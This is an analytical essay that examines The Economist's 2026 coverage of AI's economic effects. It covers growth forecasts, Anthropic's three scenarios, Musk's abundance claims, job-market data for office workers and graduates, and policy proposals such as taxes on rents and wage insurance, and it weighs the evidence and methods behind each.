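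They mainly argue that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together. Automation must spread quickly across the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what AI automates, or the cost disease will limit growth. Firms must invest, and somebody must buy what they produce. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. AI must also automate research and make technology improve explosively.

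The best reply is in Trammell and Korinek's earlier review. The fifth condition is not strictly necessary, because full automation of production could bring very fast growth with only ordinary technical progress. The conditions are also linked, because automated research would speed up the arrival of machines that can do everything else. On scarce inputs, they note that natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to Earth.

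These points weaken the claim that all five conditions must hold. They weaken the forecast for the next 10-15 years much less, because the models do not predict how soon machines will be able to do physical work or how quickly firms will buy them.

Moll has also put money on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll and Ho lose if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%, so they could take the bet without thinking an explosion is likely.

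Anthropic's three scenarios for America in 2030 have growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, which covers most of the range in this debate. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the share of tasks underlying each scenario, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the effects on output and workers' share of income.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
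|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | Little changed | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario's share of tasks is close to Acemoglu's 5% and its gain is within his range, but the gain arrives by 2030 instead of over a decade. In the extreme scenario, AI does about as much of the economy's work as in Epoch's projection, yet growth reaches only about 15%. One possible reason is that Anthropic left out highly capable robots. Its reviewers also argued that it may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Workers might gain little from explosive growth. In the extreme scenario, they receive 45.2% of an economy that is 32.4% larger, almost exactly what they would have earned without AI.

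Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. The model also omits recessions, government policy and possible catastrophes. Anthropic sells AI, and its economists are not independent of the earlier research. Anton Korinek, first author of the technical paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), also co-wrote the review that The Economist relied on. According to Conversable Economist (2026), his co-author Charles Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

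### Elon Musk and infinite abundance

Musk made a more extreme prediction in his July 2026 interview with Minton Beddoes. Fortune (2026) reports that he said AI and robots would produce so much by 2036 that money would become irrelevant. When she pressed him on how the economy would get there, he offered few specifics beyond robots pushing prices down, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026).

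The Economist gives no forecast for growth in its cover leader, *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026). It accepts that AI could accomplish "astonishing feats of invention", but suspects that Musk's timetable is too short, especially for robotics. It also agrees that an infinite supply of everything would make everything free, but considers such abundance almost inconceivable. There is only one "Mona Lisa", the number of Manhattan penthouses is limited, and 8.3bn people would need vast amounts of energy and raw materials.

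The leader's better objection is that Musk's future requires enormous investment in AI and robots, but people have no reason to save if money is about to become worthless. A year earlier, The Economist had argued that much higher interest rates would persuade people to lend. Under Musk's assumptions, no interest rate would be high enough, because lenders would get back money they no longer needed.

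## Is AI destroying jobs, and what should governments do?

In "Why AI hasn't taken your job", from May 2025, The Economist found that the share of American workers in white-collar jobs had risen very slightly over a year, according to an extract in the blog post *AI impact broadly underwhelms*. The headlines of The Economist's three main articles on jobs in 2026 give different impressions. In January it argued that AI would not wipe out office work, in May it told governments to prepare for an apocalypse, and in September it announced a boom. But it held throughout that AI had not yet destroyed many jobs.

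### Counting office jobs

The Economist reported in *Why AI won't wipe out white-collar jobs* (2026) that America had added about 3m white-collar jobs since late 2022, while blue-collar employment had stayed flat. Using six-month moving averages, it found that employment across more than 100 large white-collar occupations had risen by 4% and inflation-adjusted wages by 3%.

The paper then sorted the occupations by their tasks into technical specialists, managers and co-ordinators, care workers, and back-office employees. Only routine back-office work had shrunk. There were 20% fewer secretaries and administrative assistants and 13% fewer insurance-claims clerks, but 7% more software developers, 21% more paralegals and about 30% more project managers.

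The Economist's explanation was that most office jobs are bundles of tasks. Computers took over the routine ones and left people more time for analysis and judgement. They eliminated only jobs that were entirely routine, such as typing. The paper argued that AI should follow the same pattern, because a system that can do 95% of a task still needs a person if the other 5% requires discretion. It cited Anthropic data showing that only about 4% of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks.

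King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that two jobs equally exposed to AI can fare quite differently, which supports the idea that the mix of tasks matters. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, such as data entry.

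The 4% figure is weaker support, because it measures what people were using AI for, not what AI could do. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations rank low on current use but high on potential exposure. AI has also improved since January, when The Economist reported that it could write software by itself for five hours. That figure comes from METR, a research group that measures how long the tasks would take a skilled person, not how long the AI works. By November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours.

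A subscriber who checked the employment figures against official annual data posted three objections online. The first was that the article gave no baseline. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations grew by 9.8% between 2022 and 2025, compared with 20.5% between 2016 and 2019. Growth also slowed in every other category the subscriber checked.

This objection is valid because employment can grow even if AI is slowing that growth, and the article did not test whether it is. But the slowdown does not show that AI is to blame, since technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back.

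The second objection was that The Economist had picked small categories with unusually fast growth. For instance, "business-operations specialists, all other" had grown by almost 60%, while the broader business and financial category had grown by less than 10%. Cherry-picking is too strong a charge, because The Economist analysed over 100 occupations and reported the declines too. But it read the growth of these catch-all categories as a sign of new kinds of work, and some of that growth may only reflect changes in job titles. Such changes could also exaggerate the decline in secretaries, if some of them are now called project co-ordinators.

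The third and most damaging objection is that the annual data showed the number of paralegals falling by 2.6%, not rising by 21%. The Economist replied that it had used monthly household-survey data, averaged over six months. That explains how the figures could differ, but a gap of nearly 24 percentage points suggests the survey reaches too few paralegals to measure the change. The subscriber wrote again in February with the full list of concerns and had received no answer when the post was published.

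The broader findings are more reliable because occupations with millions of workers are easier to measure. Back-office work plausibly shrank while most other office work grew. It is less clear that AI caused the decline, since clerical and administrative work had already fallen from 18% of American employment in the 1980s to 10%.

The Economist first reported that office and administrative workers' real wages had risen by 17% since late 2022. It later corrected this to 9%, because the 17% was not adjusted for inflation. The Nightly's copy of the article, *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong*, still gives 17%.

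### Has technology ever caused mass unemployment?

In May The Economist argued in "The jobs apocalypse: a (very) short history" that new technology has never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. It relied on a 2012 paper by Robert Gordon of Northwestern University. Gordon found that GDP per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year since 1300. Countries that grew faster were catching up with a richer one.

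If output per worker rises by 2.5% and people buy no more than before, employers need about 2.5% fewer workers. In practice people spend their extra income, which creates other jobs. In the middle of the 20th century American growth reached the 2.5% ceiling, and workers at times moved between industries and occupations more than twice as fast as today. Many people remember those years for rising wages.

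Gordon's ceiling describes the past and gives no reason why growth could not be faster. A year earlier, The Economist had described how AI might raise growth to 20% a year. If that happened, the historical limit on job losses would no longer apply.

People who expect AI to hurt workers often cite "Engels' pause", the period between 1790 and 1840 when British wages barely rose after inflation while capitalists earned vast profits. Friedrich Engels described the resulting poverty in his account of Manchester's slums.

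The Economist thinks this is a poor guide to AI. Wages had grown just as slowly in the previous half-century. Steam power spread so gradually that in 1830 Britain used about 160,000 horsepower, the power of 1,000 modern cars. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5m in 1760 to 12m in 1860.

The paper also adjusted wages for inflation in two ways, and found that they grew faster relative to the price of what Britain produced than to the price of what workers bought. It concluded that employers had shared their revenue reasonably fairly, while war and tariffs on imported grain had made food expensive. That conclusion suits a newspaper founded to abolish those tariffs, but separate evidence supports it. According to CEPA, a think-tank, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that workers' share of income hardly changed between 1770 and 1860, moving from 61% to 62%.

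National averages can still hide severe losses for particular groups, such as the textile workers who smashed power looms. Crafts also wrote that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for technology that raises productivity while sharply reducing labour's share of income. Some AI executives predict that AI will do this, and the Industrial Revolution is little help in judging whether they are right.

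The paper named several signs that would show AI was different:

- American GDP per person grows by more than 2.5% a year while real wages stay weak.
- Corporate profits jump, because the gains go to capital instead of workers.
- Many industries lose large numbers of jobs.

The Economist expected AI to disrupt jobs during a recession, when weak firms close and the survivors make radical changes. Almost all the routine jobs America has lost disappeared in downturns. If this forecast is right, a calm labour market in a growing economy is only weak evidence that AI is harmless.

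### The trouble with new graduates

The Economist's best evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026) used ten years of surveys in which American universities asked recent graduates whether they were working, unemployed or in graduate school. It divided fields of study into five groups by their exposure to AI.

Between 2022 and 2024 the full-time employment rate of graduates fell by 6.6 percentage points in the fields most exposed to AI, which include computer science, and by 1.5 points in the least exposed, which include education, philosophy and civil engineering. Data from 13 universities suggest that the fall continued for the class of 2025. In the most exposed fields the rate had been stable before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it fell from nearly 70% to 55% in three years. Some of the fall may be due to graduates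 choosing further study.

In January The Economist wrote that the slowdown in entry-level hiring appeared to predate ChatGPT. Its own data later suggested otherwise, but economists still disagree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment among young workers in exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, found in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that job postings in exposed occupations had fallen as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and had begun falling before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed jobs had also begun rising before ChatGPT.

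These findings conflict less than they seem to. If firms cut hiring equally at every level, young people suffer most, because older workers already have jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that since large language models arrived, rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for the workers most exposed to AI than for others.

AI's effect is hard to separate from that of interest rates, because technology hiring peaked in 2022, just as rates rose and ChatGPT appeared. Computer-science graduates depend on technology firms more than most graduates do. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market, noting that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. That rise is a good reason not to blame AI for all of the weakness, but it does not explain why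 graduates in exposed fields have done so much worse than other graduates. AI probably accounts for part of that gap, though the data do not show how much.

### Why the leader wants action now

In its May leader, The Economist accepted that there was no evidence of AI destroying many jobs, but it still wanted governments to build a safety-net, mainly because of the politics. Perhaps 2m Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, about as many as American employers lay off in a typical month. Yet this "China shock" helped Donald Trump win office and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s. Office workers have more political influence than factory workers did, so even modest job losses could turn voters against AI.

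The other reason is that delay could make reform harder. If AI sends a growing share of income to the owners of capital, they will be better able to resist taxes.

In its leader, The Economist rejects policies that slow AI, such as levies on data centres or pressure on companies not to lay people off. It argues that AI could bring enormous benefits, including progress against disease and poverty, and that the world would be much poorer if the Luddites had succeeded.

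The leader prefers taxes on rents, meaning profits above the return that investors need. Suppose investors require 8% and a firm with $100bn of capital earns $20bn. A tax on rents would apply only to the $12bn above the required $8bn. Even at a rate of 50%, the firm would keep $14bn, so the investment would still be worth making. The leader also favours taxes on land and natural resources, and it thinks the case for inheritance tax has become stronger.

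For workers, The Economist recommends public wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. A person whose pay falls from $80,000 to $60,000 might receive half the gap for a year or two. It also recommends Danish-style policies, in which the state helps people find and train for new occupations. These policies have shortened spells of unemployment.

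The Economist acknowledges that past help for workers hurt by trade did not prevent the backlash against China. Its preferred policies may make economic sense but still fail to solve the political problem that makes them urgent. This is why the editorial considers partial public ownership of AI firms. A government stake and a well-designed tax can raise similar sums, but voters may notice shares in their own accounts more than a line in the budget. Public ownership is less useful to countries without AI giants, which would have to rely on taxes.

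Two months later, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, that also argued for acting early. They wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, and might cause large-scale job displacement. Korinek, one of the organisers, made almost the same argument as the leader, warning that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

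The statement was three short paragraphs long and proposed no specific policy, but it called for institutions to "steer" AI towards complementing people, which goes further than The Economist would. In the main dispute, reported in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that governments would be steering before they had "any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu, who signed the statement, replied that the pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so redirecting it must come first. The Economist shares the signatories' urgency about preparing, but is closer to Cochrane on whether to steer the technology.

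Not all the signatories expected mass unemployment. Acemoglu thinks 10% of jobs will probably be displaced within a decade, according to Guggenheim's *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026). In America that would be about 17m jobs, more than eight times as many as in the China shock. Spread evenly over the decade, though, it would add only about one ordinary month's lay-offs to each year. Brynjolfsson, another organiser, said in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). In a survey of 16 leading economists cited in Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

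### A million new jobs

The Economist sided with the optimists in September in *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, which estimates that AI has created around 1m jobs in America, compared with roughly 200,000 lay-offs attributed to it since mid-2023. Unemployment was 4.1%, lower than in almost 90% of months over the past half-century.

The paper first tracked five industries involved in building data centres, such as electrical contracting. It then looked at the professional occupations closest to AI, including engineers, software developers and data scientists. For each group it compared actual employment with what a broader trend would have produced:

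jobs above trend = jobs now − jobs at the start × (1 + growth in the comparison group)

The comparison for the data-centre industries was construction and manufacturing more widely, and for the AI-related occupations it was all professional employment. The excess was about 320,000 jobs in the data-centre industries and 730,000 in the AI-related occupations. The total of 1.05m is presumably the source of the headline figure.

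The Economist concedes that AI did not create all of these jobs, but creating about a fifth of them would be enough to match the 200,000 lay-offs. Two other estimates are of similar size. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute counts about 1m "AI jobs", and LinkedIn counts 640,000 AI-specific jobs plus nearly half a million in data centres. But Levanon's database relies mostly on LinkedIn career histories, so the two estimates are not independent.

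The larger part of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of trend. If about 5m people worked in computer and mathematical occupations in 2022, the subscriber's figure of 9.8% growth over the next three years leaves employment more than 500,000 jobs below where the 20.5% growth of 2016-19 would have taken it. These occupations are not exactly the ones The Economist used, and the late 2010s were unusually good for technology workers. Even so, a reasonable change of baseline can turn a large gain into a large loss.

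The data-centre jobs are easier to link to AI, but they may not last. Spending on AI infrastructure is about $500bn a year above its 2022 level, but many of the electricians and builders will be needed only while construction continues. Some would have had work anyway. Employers are struggling to find staff, and hourly pay among electrical contractors rose by nearly 8% in a year. A worker who leaves housebuilding for a data-centre contractor adds one job to the data-centre count and removes one from the comparison group, so the calculation exaggerates the gain.

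The total of 200,000 lay-offs is probably an undercount of the losses, because it leaves out jobs that firms stopped filling. American companies announced about 16,000 AI-related cuts a month in 2026, so if the total comes from the same count, more than half of it dates from this year.

A fairer comparison would use the same method to count jobs gained and jobs lost. Since January 2023 employment has fallen by about 10% among customer-service workers and 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants, while average employment grew by around 2.5% between 2023 and 2025. If each group began with 2.5m people, together they now have about 750,000 fewer jobs than if they had grown at the average rate. AI is not responsible for all of that shortfall or for all of the 1.05m new jobs. The Economist says the new jobs appear "more than enough" to offset weaker back-office hiring, but gives no figure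 for the back-office shortfall.

A YouGov survey described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) also suggests a smaller margin, with two jobs gained for every one lost rather than five. Of 1,250 American workers asked about their experience since 2023, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI, and 6% said they had found one that did not exist before AI. The 3% represents fewer than 40 respondents. It would also imply that about 5m Americans had lost jobs to AI, far more than any other count, so people are probably blaming AI for some losses it did not cause.

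### The people nobody hired

The best evidence on hiring comes from Denmark. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matched a survey of companies' use of AI to monthly payroll records and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind their trend than firms that had not adopted it. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less rather than laying people off. Wages did not respond to adoption.

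These firms employ too few people to affect the national figures, and adoption explains only about a quarter of the jobs lost in AI-exposed industries. The method also has a weakness, because early adopters may have been growing unusually fast and would have slowed down anyway. But the findings show how AI could reduce employment without appearing in lay-off counts. In America, The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* cites a former head of personnel at IBM who says companies are quietly hiring fewer people into lower-paid jobs with high turnover.

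The safety-net The Economist proposed in May includes wage insurance, which helps people who lose a job, but a graduate who never got one has no previous salary to insure. Danish-style training could help graduates more. So could paying employers to take on young workers, an idea from Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution that Platformer mentions but The Economist's leader does not.
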